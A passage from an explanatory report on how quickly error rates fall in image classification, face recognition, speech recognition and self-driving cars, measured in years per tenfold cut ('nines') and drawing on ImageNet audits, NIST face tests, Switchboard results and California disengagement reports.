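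Guo also looked at the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers get wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% have a wrong label and 26% show several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier recognised anything that was there. Most of the failures these classifiers share are therefore due to faults in the test.

These audits do not directly give the floor for the contest's top-5 scores. With five guesses, a system can often include an image's wrong label along with the right one, and nobody seems to have measured how often it can't. The table subtracts an assumed floor from each error rate before calculating the pace, and shows that the pace depends heavily on the size of that floor.

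| Assumed top-5 floor | Years per nine, 2011–2015 | Years per nine, 2015–2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3% | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 1.75% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The contest's results don't show whether the slowdown was real. It mostly was if the floor was 0.3%, the organisers' figure, but if the floor was 1.75%, the systems kept improving at the same rate and the test stopped measuring the improvement.

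### Image models now

Since the contest ended, researchers have mostly reported top-1 accuracy, which allows one guess. This accuracy has almost stopped rising on the original labels. The record in 2022 was 90.9%, and EVA-02, the strongest model Volkov and colleagues tested in 2026, scores 91.3%.

EVA-02's score on the original labels is almost exactly the highest a perfect classifier could get. Volkov and colleagues left out the images with no valid category, and 8.6% of the rest have a wrong original label, so a classifier that was always right would match the original labels at most 91.4% of the time. But EVA-02 scores only 91.4% on the corrected labels, so it still makes real mistakes. Its results on the different groups of images imply that it repeats at least a third of the wrong labels, presumably because the labels on its training photographs contain the same kinds of mistake. Northcutt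 and colleagues had already found that larger models reproduce such mistakes more than smaller ones do.

EVA-02 misclassifies 3.1% of the ImageNet images that show only one category and had a correct original label, which is 1.5 nines of reliability. This is probably the fairest single figure for a leading narrow system on ImageNet.

General systems do worse on this test. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, gets 77.6% right on the corrected labels and 80.9% on the images with one undisputed label. It does better than EVA-02 only where the original label was wrong, with 46% against 36% on the single-category images. Accuracy also depends on how the model is asked to answer. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested another general model, LLaVA-OneVision, on the same images. It was wrong 47% of the time when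 it had to pick from a list of 1,000 names, and 29% when it could answer freely and software matched its answer to the nearest name.

### Safety standards

Industries that certify dangerous equipment limit how often it may fail, and many group these limits into safety integrity levels. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) compared these levels with the failure rates of image classifiers.

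| Standard | Least demanding level | Most demanding level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation software | one failure in 1,000 hours | one in a billion hours |
| Cars | one in a million hours | one in 100 million hours |
| General industrial standard, for equipment in occasional use | one in 10 uses | one in 10,000 uses |

The best ImageNet classifiers in 2020 failed on more than one image in 100, even with five guesses per image. That error rate met only the lowest reliability level for equipment used occasionally and fell far short of every level for equipment that runs continuously. The lowest aviation level allows one failure in 1,000 hours. A camera system that classifies ten images a second handles 36 million images in that time and can get only one wrong. Lohn calculates that this requires an accuracy of 99.999997%, or about 7.6 nines. The lowest level for cars requires three more nines.

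The 2017 contest winner had 1.6 nines, about six short of that aviation level. At the contest's average pace, gaining six more would take 38 years, though seven years of data are a poor basis for such a forecast. By the rule of three, a classifier would have to label about 108 million images without an error to demonstrate that level, roughly a thousand times as many as the contest's test set contained.

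The calculation overstates what a real product needs, because it counts every wrong answer as a failure of the whole system. A car that misreads one frame may read the next correctly. Lohn points out that engineers can build a dependable system from less dependable parts by adding independent backups or letting a person take over. He also notes that people misclassify images too. But backups help only if they fail on different cases, and errors on ten photographs a second of the same confusing object are unlikely to be independent.

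A classifier could also decline to answer. Ivan Vendrov, replying to alyssavance's post, guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines on MNIST if they output "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2% of digits. Another commenter doubted that this would carry over to harder tasks without a lot of engineering. Declining also has to be safe, and Lohn notes that a car with no steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger.

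### New photographs and other measures of reliability

All these error rates come from test images that resemble the training images. To see how well the rates hold on new images, researchers collected another test set, ImageNet-V2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that existing models' top-1 accuracy was 11–14% lower on it. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, a drop of 12 percentage points raises the error rate from 24% to 36%, a loss of 0.18 nines. That is nearly as large as AlexNet's gain in 2012, though on a different measure.

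Some of this drop may come from the labels. The 2024 paper argues that the new set has more images with several valid answers, and Guo found that 67% of the ImageNet-V2 images that all 66 classifiers miss are mislabeled. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an error rate can rise on new images, but weaker evidence of how much worse the systems are at classifying them.

Lohn tested distribution shift more directly by blurring, darkening, obscuring or adding noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each at ten strengths. The accuracy of five standard networks mostly fell gradually as the damage increased. Many small scattered blots reduced accuracy more than one large block covering the same area.

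Accuracy on familiar images is also only one kind of reliability. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, evaluated more than 500 models on three tasks: recognising animals in wildlife photographs, land use in satellite images and cancer in tissue samples. They scored each model on five measures:

- accuracy on images like those in training
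- the share of that accuracy it keeps on different images, such as those from another hospital
- resistance to small changes that an attacker has designed to fool it
- calibration, or how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right
- ability to flag images unlike anything it should be handling

Most pairs of measures were almost unrelated. Models' scores on one usually explained less than 20% of the variation in the other. The main exception was that models that kept their accuracy on different images also tended to be better calibrated.

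The result depends partly on how the researchers compared the models. They scored robustness as a share of ordinary accuracy and removed the average differences between training methods before looking for correlations. In the unadjusted figures, models with higher ordinary accuracy usually had higher accuracy on different images in two of the three tasks, but not reliably in the third, cancer. A tenfold cut in errors on the usual test may therefore bring some improvement on different images, but how much varies by task.

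Some methods, including fine-tuning a model already trained on a large general collection of images, improved several measures at once, while others improved only one. Training on deliberately misleading images was the only method that consistently made models much harder to fool, but it slightly lowered their ordinary accuracy. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the study, concludes that regulators should not treat reliability as a single property with a single test. The same applies to counting nines, because an image classifier has a different error rate for each kind of image and each kind of failure, and these rates need not fall together.

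## Face recognition

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. The US government has sponsored independent tests of it since 1993, and NIST's record of the errors is probably the longest official one for a single machine-learning task. In its later tests, NIST kept the photographs secret, so developers could not tune their systems on them as they could with MNIST.

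### False matches and false non-matches

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. A false match occurs when it accepts photographs of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two photographs of one person. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011) explain in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* that a higher threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so no single threshold minimises both.

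NIST fixes the false match rate and tracks the false non-match rate, because a developer could otherwise reach almost any false non-match rate by moving the threshold. For many years it allowed one false match per 1,000 comparisons of different people. Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues (2009) give a practical reason for that choice in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results*. Their smaller tests had about 750,000 such comparisons, so a limit of one in 100,000 would have produced only about seven false matches, too few to compare systems reliably.

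The two errors are easy to confuse. The 20% error rate of 2002 was the share of genuine matches that the software rejected, but Government Executive's *Picture This* (2007) described it as the share of innocent people falsely identified as security risks.

### One-to-one matching, 1993–2010

The table shows the usual series, with one false match allowed per 1,000 comparisons. The figures up to 2006 are as printed in Government Executive, and the last is from *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011).

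| Year | False non-match rate per comparison | Photographs | Years per nine since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | nearly 80% | first government test set | |
| 1997 | 54% | same set | 24 |
| 2002 | 20% | visa photographs | 12 |
| 2006 | 1% | new high-resolution portraits | 3.1 |
| 2010 | 0.3% | visa photographs from 2002 | 7.6 |

The error rate fell about 260-fold over the 17 years, or 2.4 nines, a pace of one nine every seven years. Phillips, in *Face & Ocular Challenges (FOCS)*, rounds this up to three orders of magnitude. Changes in the test account for much of the apparent sharp acceleration after 2002 and the later halving of the pace.

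Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues (2007) note in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* that the 1993 algorithm needed a person to mark the position of the eyes, while the 1997 algorithm ran without human help. The gain in reliability between them therefore understates the progress. The photographs changed in 2002, so nobody can say how much of the next gain came from better software.

The largest distortion is in 2006, when the new portraits came from a six-megapixel camera and had about 400 pixels between the eyes, against 75 in the visa photographs. The portraits were also taken at most eight months apart, while some pairs of visa photographs were three years apart. But NIST also ran the 2006 algorithms on the old visa photographs and used the same photographs again in 2010, so the results on them form a much cleaner series.

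| Year | False non-match rate on the same visa photographs | Years per nine since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | 20% | |
| 2006 | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| 2010 | 0.3% | 4.3 |

Reliability improved at an almost perfectly steady pace when the photographs were held constant. The usual series gained 1.3 nines between 2002 and 2006, about 0.9 from better algorithms and the other 0.4 from better photographs.

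This is the best evidence so far in any domain for equal time per nine, but it consists of three measurements, and the middle one depends on a single company. Toshiba's algorithm missed 2.4–2.7% of matches on the visa photographs in 2006, while the next four entrants missed about 5%. Toshiba's results were also inconsistent across the other sets of photographs. If the 2006 figure were 5%, the pace would be 6.6 years per nine before that year and 3.3 after it.

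Developers could also cut errors tenfold without a better algorithm. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Supplemental Report*, Grother (2004) combined the scores of three existing systems on several photographs of each person. This reduced false non-matches to a tenth of those made by the best system using one photograph.

### Searching millions of faces, 2010–2018

Police and passport offices often need to search for a face in a large collection, called a gallery. A limit of one false match per 1,000 comparisons is too loose for this, because a search of 1.6 million people would return about 1,600 wrong ones. NIST instead measures misses per search, in two ways. For investigations, where a person checks the candidates, it counts how often the right person is not first on the list. For automatic use, it sets a threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for someone outside the gallery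 returns anyone, then counts how often the right person scores below it.

Progress was slow at first. Between 2010 and 2013, the Japanese company NEC cut its misses by about 30%, and other active developers cut theirs by around 10%. At those rates, a tenfold cut would take NEC roughly 20 years and the others more than 60. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) then repeated the 2013 test exactly, with the same gallery of 1.6 million people.

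| What counts as a miss | October 2013 | June 2018 | Years per nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 3.6 |
| Right person not top of the list | 4.1% | 0.23% | 3.7 |
| Right person below the strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6.0 |

NIST's well-known statement that software became 20 times better at searching between 2014 and 2018 comes from the first two rows. Those years are roughly the dates of the reports, but the tests were four years and eight months apart.

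Grother and colleagues attribute the gains to deep convolutional networks, which replaced or absorbed the older methods across the industry. By 2018, at least 28 developers had beaten the best algorithm of 2013. Some cut their misses as much as fivefold between February and June 2018. Image classification had moved to deep convolutional networks a few years earlier, after AlexNet.

From 2010 to 2018, the best systems gained about 1.4 nines in ranking the right person first, or one nine about every six years. A forecaster in 2013 who extended the trend since 2010 would have expected almost no progress, while one in 2018 who extended the trend since 2013 would have expected another nine by early 2022. A steady exponential decline in errors fits the results for visa photographs well but fits the results for these searches badly.

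Products also varied widely around the average. In the 2018 test, error rates in the same scenario ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%. A buyer who chose the wrong supplier could lose two nines of reliability, more than the industry had gained in eight years.

### Results since 2018

The series breaks again in 2018, when NIST introduced a harder set of police photographs covering 12 million people. At most thresholds, algorithms missed about twice as many people in the new set as in the old one, even with galleries of equal size. The best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches of the full gallery, or 0.27% after NIST corrected for wrongly labelled photographs.

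According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, the best system in February 2023 had an error rate of 0.12% with a gallery of 12 million. If this is the same kind of search, the pace since June 2018 works out to a tenfold cut in errors about every eight years from the uncorrected 2018 figure, or every 13 years from the corrected one. The slower estimate is probably fairer, because label mistakes alone affected 0.18% of searches in 2018, and a system could hardly have reached 0.12% unless NIST had cleaned the labels or allowed for them.

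The latest results are harder to place on this curve. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that it ranked first in most of NIST's search tests and had cut its errors in matching visa photographs with border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. A 40% cut in one year is 0.22 nines, or 4.5 years per nine. But the company gave no error rate, and its improvement may partly reflect catching up with rivals.

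In one-to-one matching, NIST now usually sets a limit of one false match per million comparisons. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the leaders barely changed between January and the March 2026 update. Even the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs had a false non-match rate of 1.08%. An undated page by the supplier Neurotechnology gives a rate of 0.32% for the best algorithm on such photographs at the same limit.

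That is almost the same as the best false non-match rate of 2010, but the software now achieves it with a thousand times fewer false matches. If the border photographs are about as hard as the old visa ones, developers made three tenfold cuts in false matches in at most 16 years, or one every 5.3 years or less. Comparing only false non-match rates would suggest that progress had stopped, so the measured pace depends on which error rate the tester holds fixed.

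### Hard conditions

Most of these error rates are for people who faced the camera in good light. In NIST's 2002 test, the best systems recognised 90% of people indoors but only 50% outdoors, with one false match allowed per 100 comparisons. In 2006, the best algorithms missed 1% of matches between well-lit portraits but 10–15% when one of the two photographs had uncontrolled lighting, so poor lighting increased errors about tenfold.

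Recognition in poor lighting was still improving despite the gap. Phillips and colleagues report that the lowest error rate on a similar public challenge in January 2005 had been 24%, so the rate roughly halved in about a year. However, developers had measured the earlier result themselves, on different photographs.

The 2013 and 2018 searches offer a better comparison because they used identical photographs. Misses at the strict threshold fell sixfold, while failures to rank the right person first fell 18-fold. The remaining misses at the strict threshold come mostly from poor photographs, ageing and lookalikes. In these cases the right person often still ranks first, but with a score below the threshold. On this evidence, the hard cases improved more slowly, taking six years per nine instead of 3.7. On the newer set with 12 million people, even the best algorithm missed 10.7% at the strict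 threshold, so an operator running it without human checks would get less than one nine of reliability.

#### Ageing

To measure the effect of ageing, Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with photographs taken up to 18 years later. The table shows how often four of the algorithms failed to rank the right person first.

| Algorithm | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 18 years |
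| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 0.32% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Megvii | 0.94% | 4.7% | 11.1% |
| ISystems | 1.01% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Rank One | 2.12% | 7.1% | 15.4% |

Even the best algorithm lost 0.7 nines when photographs were 18 years old rather than two. Megvii and ISystems were almost equal on recent photographs, but after 18 years Megvii made nearly three times as many errors, a difference that a buyer who tested only recent photographs would have missed. Microsoft's advantage over Rank One grew from about sevenfold to nearly tenfold. Better software can therefore help with old photographs at least as much as with new ones, but comparing products in a single year can't show how quickly errors fell on either.

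#### Gallery size and twins

A larger gallery raises the error rate surprisingly little when a person checks the results. Increasing the gallery 19-fold, from 640,000 people to 12 million, raised the best algorithm's error rate from 0.27% to 0.45%, a loss of 0.22 nines. The larger gallery contains more lookalikes, but true matches usually still score higher.

The general improvement in accuracy had not extended to twins when NIST tested five algorithms on them. NIST enrolled one twin and searched with a photograph of the other, which should return no match. All five algorithms returned the wrong identical twin at least 99% of the time, and they also failed to distinguish same-sex fraternal twins. Twins make up about 3.4% of US births, so this is a real source of false matches.

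#### Demographic groups

An operator normally sets one threshold for everybody, so both error rates can differ between groups even when the average looks good. In the 2010 police photographs, algorithms recognised men more easily than women, heavier people more easily than lighter ones, and Asian people more easily than white people. Younger people were harder for some algorithms to recognise and easier for others. Grother's supplement to the 2002 test had also found Chinese people markedly easier to recognise.

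These differences may come from how the photos are taken rather than from the faces. NIST's researchers point out that women are shorter on average, so a camera at a fixed height may photograph them from a worse angle. The figures mostly concern missed matches, while the main danger in a police search is a false match that points to an innocent person.

Suppliers now compete on this second kind of error. In 2022, Idemia said NIST's results showed nearly identical false match rates across groups for its software, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. In 2026 it claimed a place in the top tier for fairness in false positives. Both are a seller's claims about its own product, and neither gives the rates for the same group in successive years that are needed to calculate a pace for each group. The steadiest series in the record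 has a pace of about 4.4 years per nine. That pace may not hold for other populations, because more than 99.5% of the people in the 2006 test's visa photographs were born in Mexico.

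## Speech recognition

Speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text. Its best-known test is Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on a set topic, and researchers have published error rates on it since the 1990s. Progress nearly stopped in the 2000s and resumed when researchers changed methods, which makes Switchboard a difficult case for the idea that tenfold cuts in errors come at a steady pace.

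### Word error rate

The standard measure compares a system's transcript with a reference transcript written by people. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, give the formula:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) ÷ words in the reference

Suppose someone says the ten words "please send the report to Anna before noon on Friday", and the system writes "please send in the report to Hannah before noon Friday". It has inserted "in", substituted "Hannah" for "Anna" and deleted "on", so its word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. All three mistakes count equally, although only the wrong name would change who receives the report. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

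Speech recognition errors are counted per word. At a word error rate of 5%, a ten-word sentence has about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes if errors are independent.

### Telephone conversations, 1995–2021

The first four figures below come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015). The 2017 figure comes from a Microsoft announcement, and the last comes from *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021).

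| Year | Word error rate | Nines gained since the row above | Years per nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 43% | | |
| 2000 | 19.3% | 0.35 | 14 |
| 2004 | 15.2% | 0.10 | 39 |
| 2015 | 8.0% | 0.28 | 39 |
| 2017 | 5.1% | 0.20 | 10 |
| 2021 | 4.3% | 0.07 | 54 |

The error rate fell exactly tenfold, so speech recognition gained one nine in 26 years. None of the shorter periods had a pace close to that average.

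The row for 2015 covers a period in which progress stalled and then resumed. Until about 2010, the leading systems treated speech as a chain of hidden states and used mixtures of bell curves, called Gaussian mixtures, to judge how well each state fitted a short slice of sound. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) explain in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that a deep neural network could replace the Gaussian mixtures directly, so developers kept the rest of their systems. Seide, Li and Yu (2011) made this change in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* and cut errors on one set of phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. That step added 0.17 nines, more than the record had gained between 2000 and 2004.

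Microsoft said in 2013 slides that the research community had made no improvement for more than ten years before this. IBM's figures show some improvement up to 2004, and that year's 15.2% error rate was better than it looks because the recordings were harder. A later IBM system got 10.1% of words wrong on the 2004 recordings and 7.2% on those from 2000, and IBM's 2021 system got 5.2% and 4.3% wrong. These results suggest that 15.2% on the 2004 recordings corresponds to roughly 11–13% on those from 2000. The table below assumes that the record did not improve again until 2010.

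| Period | Years per nine, published figures | Years per nine, 2004 figure adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995–2000 | 14 | 14 |
| 2000–2010 | 96 | 40–54 |
| 2010–2017 | 15 | 18–21 |

Either way, progress in the slow decade was at most half as fast as in the years around it, so the pace was not steady. The adjustment also leaves out the 1995 test, which used yet another set of recordings, so the first row is approximate.

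The standstill fits Kelly's view that the next nine needs an invention, but it may also be partly because fewer teams were trying to beat the record. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) mentions that telephone speech had been a task in government-sponsored research about a decade earlier.

More data explains only a little of the recovery. In Microsoft's 2016 experiments, training the same network on 2,000 hours of speech instead of 300 lowered its error rate from 7.7% to 6.6%, a gain of 0.07 nines. By 2021, IBM's best system trained on just 300 hours reached 5.0%, lower than Microsoft's best result with 2,000 hours five years earlier.

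The long-run average pace does not show the stall, but it would have given a better forecast than the recent pace. In 2015, Saon and colleagues put human performance at about 4% and estimated from historical trends that machines could reach it within a decade. At the average pace since 1995, halving the error rate from 8% would have taken until 2023, and IBM was at 4.3% by 2021. A forecast made in 2010 from the previous decade's pace would have put the next halving 12 to 29 years away. Extending the pace of the previous two years in 2017 would have predicted 4.3% within a year, but reaching it took four.

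### The human baseline

Microsoft announced in 2016 that its system had matched human transcribers. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) describe how they made the comparison. They added the test recordings, without comment, to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm, where one person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. IBM suspected that people could do better. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers with good records work independently and a fourth check all their work.

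Both companies also used CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually than strangers do.

| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals doing routine work (Microsoft, 2016) | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Best of three careful professionals (IBM, 2017) | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
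| IBM's system, 2021 | 4.3% | 6.8% |

Microsoft's winning margin in 2016 was about 20 words on the Switchboard test, which has roughly 21,400. Stolcke and Droppo report that this difference was not statistically significant. In August 2017 Microsoft reached an error rate of 5.1%, which matched IBM's stricter human figure. IBM's researchers had called parity on CallHome "a distant dream" in March 2017, but IBM's system equalled the best transcriber on that test four years later.

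Stolcke and Droppo, who worked on the Microsoft system, call human error a moving target. IBM's transcribers and checker listened to the recordings roughly 12 to 18 times in all, and a larger team that discussed its disagreements would presumably do better. IBM's team could hear whole conversations, while Microsoft's transcribers heard isolated fragments, which may explain the large difference on CallHome.

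On a similar set of calls, even very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1–4.5% of words, and quick ones disagreed on 9.6%. Speakers slur words and refer to things that only the other person knows about, so some passages have no single right answer. The reference transcript is one group's best attempt, so a system that transcribed every word correctly would still be marked wrong on some of them. This puts a floor on the measured error rate, as wrong labels do in image datasets.

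Faria and colleagues measured part of this floor. They paid a linguist to correct the Switchboard references, and they changed some scoring rules. Many of the problems were mechanical. For example, the official software expanded every contraction, so "I'm" counted as two words. The new scoring lowered the record error rate, set by IBM's 2021 system, from 4.3% to 2.3%, while the two best commercial human transcription services scored 4.3% and 4.8%.

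By this measure the machine made about half as many errors as paid professionals, but it had some advantages. Tüske and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned it on the test recordings, and 36 of the 40 test speakers also appear in the training data. The overlap in speakers may matter less than it seems, because Stolcke and Droppo found that Microsoft's 2016 system did worse on the four new speakers, with 7.5% errors against 5.9%, but so did human transcribers, by almost the same proportion.

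The floor accounts for part of the slowdown after 2017. If two percentage points of that year's error rate also came from flaws in the test, the pace from 2017 to 2021 was 31 years per nine instead of 54. IBM's results are consistent with this. Between 2017 and 2021, its systems improved faster on CallHome, where more real errors remained (22 years per nine), than on Switchboard (37).

### Read, noisy and overlapping speech

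People reading aloud are much easier to transcribe than people talking. According to *Learning string edit distance*, speech recognition systems in summer 1996 got more than 45% of words wrong on Switchboard but under 5% on read speech. In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) estimated human transcription error at under 4% for telephone conversations and under 0.4% for sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*. Both machines and people therefore made about a tenth as many errors on read speech as on conversation, a difference as large as the improvement in Switchboard systems over 26 years.

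The standard test of read speech is now LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of audiobook recordings. Low error rates on such recordings poorly predict how well a system will work in a meeting or over a bad phone line. Lippmann found that machines fell further behind people as noise increased, and Saon and colleagues wrote in 2017 that recognisers were generally not robust when test conditions differed from training conditions.

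Overlapping voices are another weakness. Microsoft's 2016 system assumed one speaker at each end of the line. On two CallHome recordings, a second person occasionally spoke at the same end, and the system got 37.5% and 64.7% of those people's words wrong. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) reports that systems still tend to capture only one of several overlapping speakers.

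### Accents and dialects

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers, as reported in *TRIDENT* (2025). That gap is 0.27 nines, or about seven years of progress at the average pace on Switchboard. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) reviews research on this bias, but its evidence of higher error rates comes from studies from 2020 to 2022, so it can't show whether this gap has narrowed.

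Newer evidence on accents is discouraging. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 well-known systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26, between mainstream US and Vietnamese English.

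The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of those, it widened back to its average with the latest releases. In the other, the system that did best on Vietnamese English still had a gap of ten points. With a gap that size, a system that gets 3% of words wrong in the standard accent would get 13% wrong in the other accent, a loss of more than half a nine of reliability.

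Newer systems were sometimes far worse than older ones. Meta's MMS, released in 2023 to cover more than 1,000 languages, had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than an earlier OpenAI system's on one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Metzger and colleagues blame the choice of tests. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports accounted for accents at all, so developers could make a system worse for some speakers without noticing.

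These results describe typical releases more than the best available product. The study used the worst-served accent in each dataset, and several of the systems were designed for goals other than accuracy in English. A buyer who tested products on the right accent could avoid the worst ones.

Training a model on the kind of speech it handles poorly can quickly remove many of its errors. TRIDENT describes work by Madden and colleagues, who collected about 43 hours of Jamaican Patois. A large version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, got 89% of the words wrong, while a smaller version with further training on Patois got 30% wrong. That is a gain of 0.47 nines, more than Switchboard systems made between 2000 and 2015. But the team's fitted power law has an exponent of 0.269 for data, so cutting errors tenfold from there with data alone would take about 5,200 times as much, an even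 larger multiple than Hestness and colleagues' exponent for speech implies.

### Invented text

Whisper sometimes transcribes fluent sentences that nobody said. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts. Roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. The problem was worse in recordings with long pauses, which *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes are a symptom of aphasia, a language disorder. Patients with aphasia may therefore be among the people most affected.

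Invented sentences barely change the word error rate. Suppose one in 100 transcripts, each 1,000 words long, contains an invented sentence of ten words. This adds only 0.01 percentage points to the word error rate, but it limits the system's reliability per transcript to 99%, or two nines. If a recording contains no speech, the word error rate is undefined, because the formula divides by the number of words in the reference transcript, which is zero.

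Researchers test Whisper on non-speech sounds and count how often it outputs text. In one test, the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of inputs. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, reported 86.88% for the same version on different sounds. The rate depends so much on the choice of sounds that comparing tests from different years can't show how quickly errors are falling.

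Developers have found some partial remedies. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity as it ran, which reduced their figure to 27.33%, or by half a nine, but slightly increased errors on real speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found that the same invented phrases recur, so software can use a list of them to delete them from transcripts. Inventions in the middle of real speech are harder to catch. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) found that checks on the text alone work less well without a reference transcript, which someone using Whisper on a new recording does not have. Reading the model's internal state worked better.

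## Self-driving cars

Karpathy based his claim that each tenfold cut in errors takes the same amount of work on his years developing self-driving software at Tesla. Driving is therefore the natural place to test the claim, but it is also one of the hardest. Researchers scored image, face and speech systems on fixed sets of photographs or recordings, whereas developers test cars on public roads and change the vehicles, software and cities from year to year. The public records also count three different kinds of failure.

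### Disengagements and crashes

A disengagement happens when a self-driving car hands control to the person at the wheel, or that person takes it. California's definition, quoted in *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (Crowe, 2019), covers cases where the autonomous mode switches off because the technology has failed. Companies also had to report cases where the safety driver took over because of some other concern. A critical disengagement is one that the driver believes prevented something dangerous, such as a collision or running a red light. A crash rate counts actual collisions, usually per million miles, and depends on how severe a collision must be to count.

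Rates of disengagements, injury crashes, and crashes with serious or fatal injuries can't be plotted as one trend line. In 2025, Waymo's test cars in California had one disengagement every 19,234 miles, according to figures published by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. According to Waymo's safety data, its driverless taxis have had one crash with a reported injury per 1.5 million miles, and one with a serious or fatal injury per 90 million. On a single chart, the difference between the first figure and the last would look like a gain of 3.7 nines, even though all three describe the same company at roughly the same time.

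There is no fixed rate for converting one measure of failure into another, such as disengagements into crashes. Nobody outside a company knows what share of its disengagements would have ended in a crash, and that share depends on how cautious its drivers are. A company that tells its drivers to take over earlier will have more disengagements and possibly fewer crashes.

### California's disengagement reports

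Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies to report disengagements during testing. The table shows the results for Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project.

| Year | Miles per disengagement | Nines gained since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 5,128 | |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 0.04 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 0.29 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 0.43 |
| 2021 | about 7,900 | −0.58 |
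| 2025 | 19,234 | 0.38 |

The first two figures come from The Robot Report, the third from Waymo (2019), and the fourth from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). The 2021 figure comes from the transportation journalist Hawkins, and the last from Consumer Watchdog.

Measured by its disengagement rate, Waymo gained 0.77 nines from 2016 to 2020, a rate of one nine every 5.2 years. Over the full nine years it gained 0.57, or one every 16 years. But in that time Waymo went from testing with safety drivers to running a taxi service without drivers, so the disengagement rate must leave out much of its progress.

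The fall in 2021 came after Waymo introduced a new vehicle. The reports also cover only testing. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), companies don't have to report disengagements once they operate under a deployment permit. Waymo's most proven cars therefore dropped out of the data as its service grew. Waymo drove 3.3 million test miles in California in 2025, less than its driverless fleet was driving each week by early 2026.

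Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported much faster improvement. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, its rate fell from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under three in September 2016. That is about 2.2 nines in 15 months, but Cruise drove less than five miles in the first of those months, so the starting rate is based on two or three disengagements. By 2020 it drove 28,520 miles per disengagement, a further gain of at most 1.9 nines, or about one every two years. In 2022 it reported 9 disengagements in roughly 863,000 miles, a gain of another half a nine in two years.

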